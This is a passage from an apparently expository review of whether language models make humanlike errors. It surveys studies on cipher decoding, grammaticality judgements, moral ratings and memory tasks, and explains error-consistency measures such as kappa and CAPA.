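The main rival explanation of humanlike errors is that models learned them from human writing. This is clearly true of some errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that base models, which have only learned to predict text, can repeat factual errors from their training data, and that post-training removes some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. A model that repeats a myth needn't have anything else in common with a person who believes it.

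A model can also copy people less directly. It could learn from accurate recipes that stews and stoves go together, even if nobody had ever written down the wrong answer about Ali's stew. It could pick up a general habit, such as preferring an option that sounds safe, from thousands of people who showed that habit in different situations.

One way to investigate is to find out when in training a bias appears. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, measured 32 biases familiar from human psychology, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls people's estimates towards it. They trained every combination of two base models and two sets of examples for turning a base model into an assistant. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models with the same assistant training, so the biases came mainly from the first stage,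 when a model learns to predict text. But during that stage a model both sees people's mistakes and develops its own ways of processing, so the result fits either explanation.

A model can't have memorised the answer to a new question. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) took a sports story on the day it appeared and replaced most of its words with nonsense. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro still turned "he dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs" back into a player's 88 receptions for 884 yards, though it got the teams wrong. But the model succeeded at something most people would struggle to do, so this result isn't an example of a shared error. Studdiford and Lupyan's problems were also new, so models probably hadn't memorised people's answers to them, but they could still have learned a habit from people that produced similar answers.

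### Training without human mistakes

A stricter test removes the human mistakes from the training data. People sometimes write "the key to the cabinets are", making the verb agree with the nearest noun instead of the subject. *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans* (2018) trained networks on Wikipedia sentences to predict whether the next verb would be singular or plural, after discarding every example in which the subject and verb disagreed. The networks still made the mistake, which they can't have copied because no examples of it were left. Like people, they made it more often when a singular subject was followed by a plural noun than when a plural subject was followed by a singular noun.

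The resemblance had limits. In sentences with relative clauses, the networks made more of these errors and people made fewer. The networks were also an older, recurrent type that reads one word at a time, and the researchers trained them only for this task. So a humanlike error can arise without copying, but a system that makes it won't necessarily match the rest of the human error pattern.

Experiments on memory go further by leaving out human language. People tend to remember the start of a list best (the primacy effect), and they also remember the end well. *Decoding the Enigma* (2023) found both patterns in networks that had never seen human data, and they grew stronger with longer lists. *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models* (2025) found the primacy effect in another type of network trained on an artificial memory task, which the researchers chose to keep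 out human biases. These experiments are close to the data-stream experiment that the commenter on the 2023 post proposed.

The details of memory errors give less support to shared processing. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compared how people and models recall strings of digits. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71.2% of the time. For two methods that brought models' overall memory limits closer to people's, the figures were 56.1% and 94.1%. A person and a model could therefore fail on the same string but make different mistakes within it. GPT-5.4 also behaved much more like people after seeing a few examples from the same kind of task, while examples from other tasks made little difference. Imitation can evidently produce some humanlike forgetting, even if it isn't the only cause.

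### A model that has seen only sums

The most ambitious test concerns choices about money. Suppose someone can have £70 for certain or an 80% chance of £100. The gamble's expected value is its probability times its payoff, 0.8 × £100 = £80, yet many people take the £70. Chatbots are often similarly cautious, but they could have learned this from people. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a small model only on a million computer-generated sums like "0.5*100=+50", so it saw no English text or human decisions.

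They then gave the model the arithmetic behind thousands of gambles, extracted its internal numbers and used them to predict what people had chosen. In the largest set of gambles, these numbers accounted for 70.8% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 21.0% for the same network before training and 51.5% for prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of such choices.

The model made no choices itself, so this result doesn't mean that it chose as people do. The researchers fitted a formula to connect its internal numbers to human choices, and a flexible formula can find human patterns in numbers that the model would use quite differently. For Llama 3, an ordinary language model, the internal numbers accounted for 66.2% of the variation, but the choices it favoured accounted for only 14.2%.

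The stronger evidence is in the small model's numbers before they were connected to human choices. They differed too little between middling probabilities and changed more steeply for losses than for gains. Prospect theory describes both distortions in people. On the theory's measure of probability distortion, where 1 means no distortion, the model scored 0.58 and people score about 0.61 for gains. The model weighted losses 1.4 times as heavily as gains, while people weight them roughly 2.25 times as heavily.

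These distortions were clearest when the sums used realistic numbers. Zhu and colleagues chose probabilities to match the phrases English speakers use for them, and amounts to match payments from British bank accounts. With evenly spread numbers, the model's internal distortions looked less human. So although the model wasn't trained on human decisions, it was trained on the kinds of numbers people meet in everyday life. Its distortions may be humanlike because it was trained on a problem similar to the one people face, whether or not it solves that problem in a similar way.

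## The case that errors reflect the training task and the test

The small arithmetic model that Zhu and colleagues trained looked more human when its sums used the kinds of numbers people meet in everyday life. We should expect this on the third view of errors. Before researchers ask whether an error is humanlike or alien, they should ask what the system was trained to do and how they tested it. The training or the test could have caused the error, in which case it would reveal little about whether the system thinks like a person.

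### Predicting errors from training

Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which depend much less on buried food. A biologist who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted the difference.

*Embers of Autoregression* applies this reasoning to language models. Developers train them mainly to predict the next token of internet text, so the models should do best when the right answer is a likely piece of text and when people often write about the task. The paper predicts that this will hold even for tasks with a fixed answer, where likelihood should be irrelevant.

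Its main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, going back to A after Z. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Decoding works the same way for every shift, but some shifts are much more common online than others. People on forums use 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, Julius Caesar used 3, and 1 is the obvious choice for explaining the idea.

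In 2023, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences correctly when each letter had been shifted one place along the alphabet and 76% when the shift was three, but only 2% when it was two. It got about half right with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any other shift. Anyone who can count back one letter or three can also count back two, so GPT-4 can't simply have been counting. With a shift of 13, it also did better when the hidden message was an ordinary sentence (51% correct) than when it was a jumble of words (13%).

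Bayes' rule explains why the message might matter. The probability of a decoding, given the code, is proportional to two numbers multiplied together:

P(decoding | code) ∝ P(code | decoding) × P(decoding)

The first number measures how well the decoding fits the code, and the second how likely those words are as text. The second number makes no difference for a perfect decoder, because every wrong decoding has a fit of zero, but it can make a great deal of difference when a decoder is slightly unsure of the letters. One test sentence was a question about whether some people were building a bridge of their "owl". In code, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja", and GPT-4 wrote "own". Suppose, using invented odds, that "owl" fits the code 20 times as well as "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as likely in that sentence. Combining the two makes "own" the more probable answer by 50 to 1. The paper doesn't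 claim that models carry out this calculation, only that they should behave roughly as if they did.

GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10, and it sometimes produced likely text instead of the original message. It decoded a sentence about a university professor as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

The same pattern appeared in other tasks that have a common version and an equally simple rare one.

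| Task | Common version | GPT-4 correct | Rare version | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list of words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Form a word from a list of words | Use their first letters | 76% | Use their second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Disguise a sentence | Pig Latin, with "-ay" endings | 39% | An invented variant with "-uv" endings | 13% |

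GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in ascending order (82%) and descending order (80%), which suggests that sorting backwards is not harder in itself. Both numerical orders are common online, whereas alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often as its reverse.

### What happened with later models

GPT-4's scores are now out of date, but the published version of the paper, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), also reported the pattern in models from Anthropic, Meta and Google.

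In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether this pattern persisted in an early version of OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem before answering. The gap between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For instance, o1 was right 99.9% of the time when it had to use the second letters of words. But its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The gap between tasks also returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i".

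The model was almost always right with both first and second letters, but it wrote far more reasoning tokens when it used second letters.

Shift ciphers have since become easy for strong models. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 on seven-letter words with all 25 shifts. With a simple prompt, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting got 98.4% right, GPT-4o 79.5%, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B 0.8%. But all the words were likely ones, so these scores don't show whether models still make more errors on unlikely messages.

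Other work from 2026 found effects of likelihood in different tasks. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, showed small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random letters give no clue to the shift, yet each model clearly favored some shifts over others. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested whether models could unscramble expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On average, they restored 30.2% of the common expressions and 9.9% of the rare ones. This is weaker evidence than that from the ciphers, because no rule gives the answer and a person who had never met an expression would struggle too.

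This view can be tested, even though its supporters can credit the training in reasoning when a gap shrinks and the training in prediction when a gap remains. It would have been wrong if models had decoded unlikely messages as well as likely ones, or better.

*Embers of Autoregression* includes no tests of people, so it can't settle whether these errors are unhuman. It suggests that people probably have most of the same weaknesses to a lesser degree. In earlier experiments, people often read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" as if the daughter received the candle, so the paper predicts that people decoding the bridge sentence would also write "own". However, it predicts that people would be much better at applying one method to every shift.

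The paper also recommends that researchers first use a model's training to find its particular weaknesses, and only then compare it with people. Tests borrowed from psychology target errors that people make, so they may miss errors that only models make. Psychologists study garden-path sentences, for example, because people misread them. A model could make all the same misreadings and many others that nobody has looked for.

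### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a particular occasion. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence late at night hasn't forgotten any grammar.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in a 2020 paper, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, that researchers should draw the same distinction for machines. Some image-recognition systems confidently label patches of what looks like television static as animals. A person would say the picture shows nothing, but the machine has to choose from a fixed list of labels that doesn't include "nothing". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou showed people such pictures and asked them to guess the machine's label, people tended to guess correctly. Part of the difference between people and machines came from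 the answers each was allowed to give.

Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons. Researchers can give machines some human limits, such as blurrier vision, or give people some of the machines' limits, such as a fixed list of labels. Sometimes they may need to give people and machines different tasks, if the same task would make different demands on each.

Andrew Lampinen's work on nested sentences, such as the one about the keys and the man near the cabinet, is the clearest example for language. The original comparison tested models without the practice that people had received. The models overtook people when Lampinen gave them a short prompt, which still contained much less than the instructions and practice given to people. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have been no better than chance on the hardest sentences when they started.

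Giving a model the same learning task as people doesn't always make it respond as they do. Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, put GPT-4o and o3-mini through the learning and test stages of three experiments in which people had learned invented languages. In one language, some nouns formed their plural with "-ka" and the rest were irregular. Adults who had learned five regular nouns and four irregular ones used "-ka" for 65% of new nouns. With three regular and six irregular, they used it for 51.7%. The figures for o3-mini were similar, at 75.6% and 56.7%, but GPT-4o's were 41.7% and 5%.

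In the second experiment, people got better at judging sentences as the test went on, but neither model did. In the third, both models resembled people. So o3-mini's resemblance to people varied by task. The preparation also differed somewhat, since people learned the plurals from pictures and the models learned them from paragraphs of text.

People who believe in a model's hidden competence may blame the test for every failure. Lampinen avoided this by identifying a particular disadvantage, removing it and showing that the result changed. Without such evidence, the claim that a test was unfair is only a guess.

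### Asking whether a sentence is grammatical

The argument over competence has been sharpest in the study of grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models, including the ChatGPT of early 2023, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, and asked about each one ten times. They also asked 80 people the same question.

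The models were right 57% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They answered yes 75% of the time, so they did well on the grammatical sentences and badly on the others. One of them, text-davinci-003, answered yes 89% of the time. About one answer in five differed from the model's previous answer about the same sentence. Dentella and colleagues thought this inconsistency especially telling, because people can be inconsistent when they are tired or distracted, but models don't get tired or distracted and so should be at least as consistent as people.

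This distinguishes competence from performance in people but not in models. Software normally chooses a model's tokens partly at random, and the researchers kept the default settings, so some variation in the answers was to be expected. But the variation can't all be dismissed as noise, because a confident model would have assigned nearly all of the probability to "yes" or "no" and would seldom have switched.

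*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) responded by comparing the probabilities that models assigned to the grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentences, instead of asking the models for judgments. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to "I ate an apple" than to "I eated an apple". By this measure the models were highly accurate, and their probabilities also tracked finer differences in how people judged the sentences.

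A habit of saying yes can't affect this measure, because the model never gives a yes-or-no answer. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, also favours comparing sentences over asking for judgements. It argues that direct questions are unreliable, because they may underestimate a model's knowledge of syntax and add demands that make its errors hard to interpret. To answer such a question, a model has to talk about English as well as use it well.

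Evelina Leivada and colleagues replied that applying different standards to people and models overestimates the models. They have a point, because the people judged sentences one at a time, whereas a model passes the probability test if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Probability can't easily be used to judge a single sentence, because it also depends on length and word choice. A short ungrammatical sentence may well be more probable than a long grammatical one.

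In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) tried to meet the objection about talking about English by asking about meaning instead. They gave 400 people and seven models questions about short texts. One text stated that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. As a group, the models did no better than chance, though ChatGPT-4 got 83% right. People were mostly right and rarely changed their answers.

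The models did better when they had to answer in one word than when they could answer at length, while the format made no difference to people. This result supports both sides, because people's understanding held up under a change of format that changed the models' performance, but it also shows that a model's score depended on how the researchers asked. The researchers added that ChatGPT-4 did worse than the best people, because 51 of the 400 got everything right. That comparison is uneven, since it sets one model against the top eighth of a large group.

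According to the paper, people may not notice at first that "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack" lacks a verb, but they can work out what is wrong if given time. The researchers knew of no comparable explanation for models' mistakes. Reasoning models have since gained something like that extra time, so a fair comparison today would give time to think to both people and models, or to neither.

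The two sides measured different things, and both can be right about what they measured. A model can assign higher probability to grammatical sentences and still fail to use that information when answering a question. Its wrong answers are then partly due to the question. Models don't always tend to say yes, either. When Ma and Xu had o3-mini judge sentences in an invented language, it rejected nearly all of them, including the grammatical ones. Most garden-path experiments also use yes-or-no questions, so a tendency to say yes could be mistaken for a humanlike misreading of the sentence about the deer.

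### Tests that make models look too human

Poor test conditions can also hide differences. In earlier research, GPT-3.5 rated the morality of 464 short scenarios almost exactly as people did, with a correlation of 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words, or even a single letter, to alter the meaning substantially. They asked 374 people to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

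| Scenario, with the change | People's average rating | GPT-4o-mini's average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the lift door on an elderly neighbour → an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

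On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. On the altered ones, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Even the ratings from Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments, moved by only 1.25.

The match on the original scenarios was less impressive than it looked. People's average rating for each was either below −1.9 or above 2.3, so a model could get a very high correlation just by telling good deeds from bad ones. Many of the altered scenarios fell between those values, where that distinction isn't enough to match people's ratings.

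Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. The cipher errors suggest how this might happen. "To shame him" and "to shave him" differ by one letter, like "own" and "owl", and a model may respond to the more familiar version. People also correct apparent slips as they read, but in this experiment they mostly responded to the new words as written. The instructions told both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake, and the models also saw examples of rated scenarios, so poor preparation is unlikely to explain the result.

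The choice of models is a more plausible explanation for the errors. Llama and Centaur responded more to the changes than the two GPT models did, and their ratings of the altered scenarios were closer to people's. Unlike newer models, none of the four works through a problem before answering, and a model that did might well account for the mosquito.

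## Measuring whether two solvers fail in the same way

A claim that people and models make "the same mistakes" depends heavily on how researchers compared them. In one case, a correlation of 0.97 between a model's moral ratings and people's showed little more than that the model could tell good deeds from bad ones. Comparing overall scores is the weakest method, since two solvers with equal scores may have no errors in common. Each stricter method catches differences that the weaker ones miss.

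### The same effect, with different mistakes

Psychologists often compare two conditions, such as sentences with and without a comma. If people and models both do worse without the comma, the effect has the same direction in both. Such a match is easy to achieve, because a fall from 90% to 85% has the same direction as a fall from 90% to 30%, and an effect unrelated to the human one would go the same way about half the time.

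Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, looked for differences between people and models that can remain even when an effect has the same direction in both. They turned 13 standard psychological tasks into text, gave them to 54 models with downloadable weights, and compared the results with published data from people. In the 2-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the solver says whether each one matches the letter two places earlier. Some non-matching letters are lures, which appeared recently but not two places earlier. People and models both said "match" more often to lures than to other non-matching letters, so the effect had the same direction. But the models also said "match" to a third of those other letters, which people rarely did.

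Two other tasks gave similar results. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in coloured ink and name the ink's colour. The models read a written label for the ink colour instead. In the digit task, the solver repeats a list of digits forwards or backwards.

| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 2-back: "match" to an ordinary non-matching letter | 7.1% | 32.8% |
| Stroop: correct when word and colour agree | 97.6% | 92.6% |
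| Stroop: correct when they conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Digits: nine forwards, correct | 32.7% | 75.0% |
| Digits: three backwards, correct | 96.1% | 61.1% |

Conflicting colours and backward lists were harder for both people and the models. Comparing only the direction of these effects would miss that the models did far better than people on long forward lists and far worse on short backward ones.

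These numbers mostly come from fairly weak models. The researchers tested no closed models, and 51 of the 54 models answered without reasoning first. The three that reasoned first were the only ones that beat people at telling real matches from lures. Among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), the excess Stroop interference shrank from 32 percentage points to about 4, although the false alarms in the 2-back task remained. The researchers also didn't give people the text versions of the tasks. The digits stayed in view for the models, which presumably explains why nine of the text versions were so easy.

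After classifying strings of letters, the solver bet one or two sweets on being right. Thirty-seven models always made the same bet, including Gemma 3 27B, which always bet one sweet even though it was right 86.7% of the time. When Hou and colleagues labelled the bets A and B and swapped the labels, 30 of the 51 models they retested chose the same letter at least 90% of the time. Most of the retested models seem to have chosen by letter rather than by amount, so their bets may not reflect an attitude to risk.

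### Ranking by difficulty

With more than two conditions, researchers can rank them from easiest to hardest for each solver and compare the rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of conditions and d is the difference between a condition's two ranks. If people and a model rank six kinds of sentence in the same order except that two neighbours are swapped, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94.

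A high correlation over so few conditions can easily be luck. Six conditions can be ordered in 720 ways, and 87 of those orders have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 with any given order. A model that ranked the conditions at random would reach 0.6 about 12% of the time. If researchers tested ten such models, the chance that at least one would reach 0.6 is over 70%. Ordinary (Pearson) correlations have the same problem. A correlation of 0.8 over seven conditions has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.97, so a correlation across a handful of garden-path sentence types is a very imprecise estimate.

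Even a reliable correlation can hide large differences. If a model scored exactly 40 points below people in every condition, its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs, yet it could miss completely different questions than people do within each condition.

### Error consistency

To find out whether two solvers miss the same questions, researchers have to go through the questions one at a time. Geirhos and colleagues count how often both solvers are right or both are wrong, which is their observed agreement. Good solvers will agree on most questions by chance, because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, their expected agreement is:

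expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written as the Greek letter kappa (κ), is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the solvers achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two solvers each get 80 out of 100 questions right. By chance, both would be right on 64 (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% of the questions. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5, and they share 12 misses, halfway between the 4 expected by chance and the maximum of 20.

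Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, also interpret kappa using a model in which the second solver copies the first solver's result, right or wrong, on some questions and does the others independently. If the two are equally accurate, kappa is the proportion copied, so a kappa of 0.5 would correspond to copying half of the results.

Kappa corrects for how many questions each solver misses, but not for how hard the questions are. Suppose two solvers get every question right in the easy half of a test and 60% right in the hard half, where their errors are unrelated. Each scores 80% overall, but kappa is 0.25 rather than 0 because all their errors fall in the hard half. *More Accurate, Less Human*, a 2026 comparison of people and vision models, therefore treats error consistency with a group of people as a measure of whether the same items are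 difficult for the model as for the people. Matched questions, such as those that differed only in whether coffee or stew was on the table, largely avoid this problem.

Kappa also tends to be low when one solver is much better than the other. A solver who scores 80% and one who scores 95% must disagree on at least 15% of the questions. Even if the better solver misses only questions that the other also misses, kappa can't exceed 0.35. A drop in kappa as models surpass people therefore wouldn't confirm the prediction that their errors will look less human, because improved accuracy alone could cause it. Klein and colleagues recommend using questions that people get right about half the time, because kappa then equals the proportion of copied results whatever the model's accuracy.

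### When there are few errors to compare

Kappa becomes unstable as solvers approach perfect scores, because a single question can then change it substantially. Suppose two solvers each answer 98 out of 100 questions correctly. Kappa is 1 if they miss the same two questions, 0.49 if they share one miss, and −0.02 if they share none.

If only one solver has a perfect score, kappa is always 0. If both do, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Solvers that make no errors can't be compared by their errors, so a kappa near zero for a very strong model may reveal little about how the model works.

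Adding questions makes estimates of kappa more precise, but slowly. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, a true kappa of 0.5 had a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide after 400 questions. That is roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in a study of 52 image-recognition models. Their reanalysis of that study supported its main finding, that people agree with one another more than with the models, but the intervals for individual models overlapped so much that the ranking of models was unreliable. As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least 1,000 questions per solver, with accuracy around 75% and never above 90%. Many reading tests that suited the models of 2023 are probably now too easy.

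### The same wrong answer

Kappa counts any two wrong answers to the same question as agreement, even if only one is a mistake people typically make.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure that distinguishes between different wrong answers. CAPA keeps the formula for kappa but changes how observed and expected agreement are calculated. Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models would choose the same option. Expected agreement is calculated as if each model, when wrong, were equally likely to pick any of the wrong options.

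In the earlier example, two solvers shared 12 misses out of 100. With four options per question, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the solvers chose the same wrong option all 12 times, CAPA would be 0.54. If they did so only 4 times, as expected if they chose among the wrong options at random, it would be 0.31. Kappa is 0.5 in both cases.

For plain yes-or-no answers, CAPA and kappa are identical because there is only one way to be wrong. Open-ended questions would give researchers more to compare, but the researchers would have to decide which answers count as the same.

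Wrong options also differ in how tempting they are, so two solvers may choose the same one just because it is the most plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a 2026 study of pairs of models, therefore judges each pair's agreement against how often other models choose the same option. A comparison with people needs a similar correction, and ideally data on which options tempt them. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) had such data for 502 reading-comprehension questions. The models' choices gave limited information about which wrong options attracted people.

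### The human ceiling

People disagree with one another, so a model's agreement with people should be compared with the human ceiling, which is how well one group of people predicts another group's answers. In one experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, people and image-recognition networks classified pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average kappa was only 0.33 between two people, and 0.07 between people and a standard network, ResNet-50. The network was therefore far from human even when 0.33, rather than 1, is taken as the ceiling.

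Researchers can also set the ceiling too low. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), the average kappa between two people was 0.489, while the best vision models scored between 0.54 and 0.59. Using 0.489 as the ceiling would make these models seem to resemble people more than people resemble each other, because the researchers compared each model with the average of ten people, a steadier target than any one person. The most typical person scored 0.616 against the same group, so the best models resembled the group about as closely as its most typical members did.

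In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated ceilings for a much wider range of tasks. They converted 258 experiments from 100 papers into a common format and gave them to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Most tested commonsense reasoning, such as judging how much blame each person deserves for an accident. For each experiment, they correlated people's average responses with each model's and squared the result to get R², the share of variation the two have in common. To estimate the ceiling, they repeatedly split the human participants into two random halves and compared them, then adjusted the result upwards because half a group gives noisier averages than a whole one.

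| Type of experiment | Best model's R² | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

The ceiling in the table is demanding because both halves come from the same study. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, which probably gives a fairer comparison. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, still well above the 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

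There is little evidence that the models differ from people because they are more accurate. Only 11 of the experiments reported accuracy, and people did slightly better than Gemini on them (79% against 73%), though the difference could be due to chance. Gemini also resembled people more in experiments where it was more accurate relative to them, but this correlation of 0.72 is weak evidence because, with only 11 experiments, its confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.93. Most of the other experiments asked for judgements about things like blame, which have no correct answer, so a model couldn't be more accurate than people on them.

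Memory of the original papers doesn't seem to explain the results either. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but its recall of titles was not significantly related to how well it matched people.

R² does not detect whether a model's ratings are consistently too harsh, and because it is a square, a model that reversed every human judgement would get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of answers, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The best model scored 0.10 on text, while groups of people compared with each other scored 0.05. By either measure, larger models with downloadable weights resembled people more, but this improved much more slowly than performance on maths and coding tests.

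### What post-training changes

Most people use language models only after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested whether this stage makes models better or worse at predicting human behavior. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. In one experiment, people saw invented compounds such as "bunkpunk" among real ones such as "seaplane" and pressed a key to say whether each was an English word.

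The researchers gave the models these transcripts and recorded the probability each model assigned to each response a person made. The measure is the negative log-likelihood, which is surprisal calculated with natural logarithms, and lower scores mean better predictions. A model that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the key the person pressed scores 0.22, while one that assigns 0.2 scores 1.61.

Models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families almost always predicted people better before post-training than after it. The average difference was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images, measured in Cohen's d, which divides the gap between two averages by how much individual values vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, so these differences are very small.

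The gap may be growing. For instruction-trained Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning and language, which matter most for comparing how people and models read.

Part of the explanation could be that post-trained models are more certain of their answers, while people are inconsistent. A model that puts nearly all of its probability on one response does badly whenever a person responds differently. But Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models' top guesses were also less accurate, so overconfidence can't be the full explanation. Telling the model details about the participant, such as age and education, made almost no difference.

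Post-training can increase or reduce a model's resemblance to people, depending on what developers train for. Centaur, the model trained on people's answers in psychology experiments, predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks (d = 0.28).

The study measured how well models predict people, which isn't quite the same as whether they make the same mistakes. A model could predict that someone would say the man hunted the deer, yet answer "no" when asked whether he did. This kind of scoring also doesn't let a reasoning model think before each answer, as it would in normal use. The study does show that a result from a base model may not hold for the assistant built from it, even though the two share most of their training.

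### Errors that models share with one another

Geirhos and colleagues tested several image networks, including CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the brain. Its kappa with people was 0.07, about the same as ResNet-50's, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.71. The two networks failed on largely the same pictures despite their very different designs, and their errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance.

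Language models also often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models answering four-option questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a larger collection of 349 models, with more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

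Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They divided 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more capable groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Mistakes in the answer key could make strong models look more alike than they are. If the official answer is wrong, every model that knows the right one will appear to make the same error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a task where models estimated quantities. The models' errors on individual questions correlated with each other at up to 0.83. An audit flagged 5.5% of the official answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only about 5%.

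The format of the test can also produce patterns that look like shared ignorance. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, studied which questions 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for certain answer letters, and this pattern depended on a single small model.

It might seem that researchers could avoid shared errors by choosing models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this helps less than expected. They looked at how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models' error rates on false claims are e₁ and e₂, and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

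shared errors = e₁e₂ + r × √(e₁(1 − e₁)) × √(e₂(1 − e₂))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.5, the terms are 0.04 and 0.08, which add up to 0.12, the same 12 shared misses in 100 as before. Lowering the correlation reduces only the second term.

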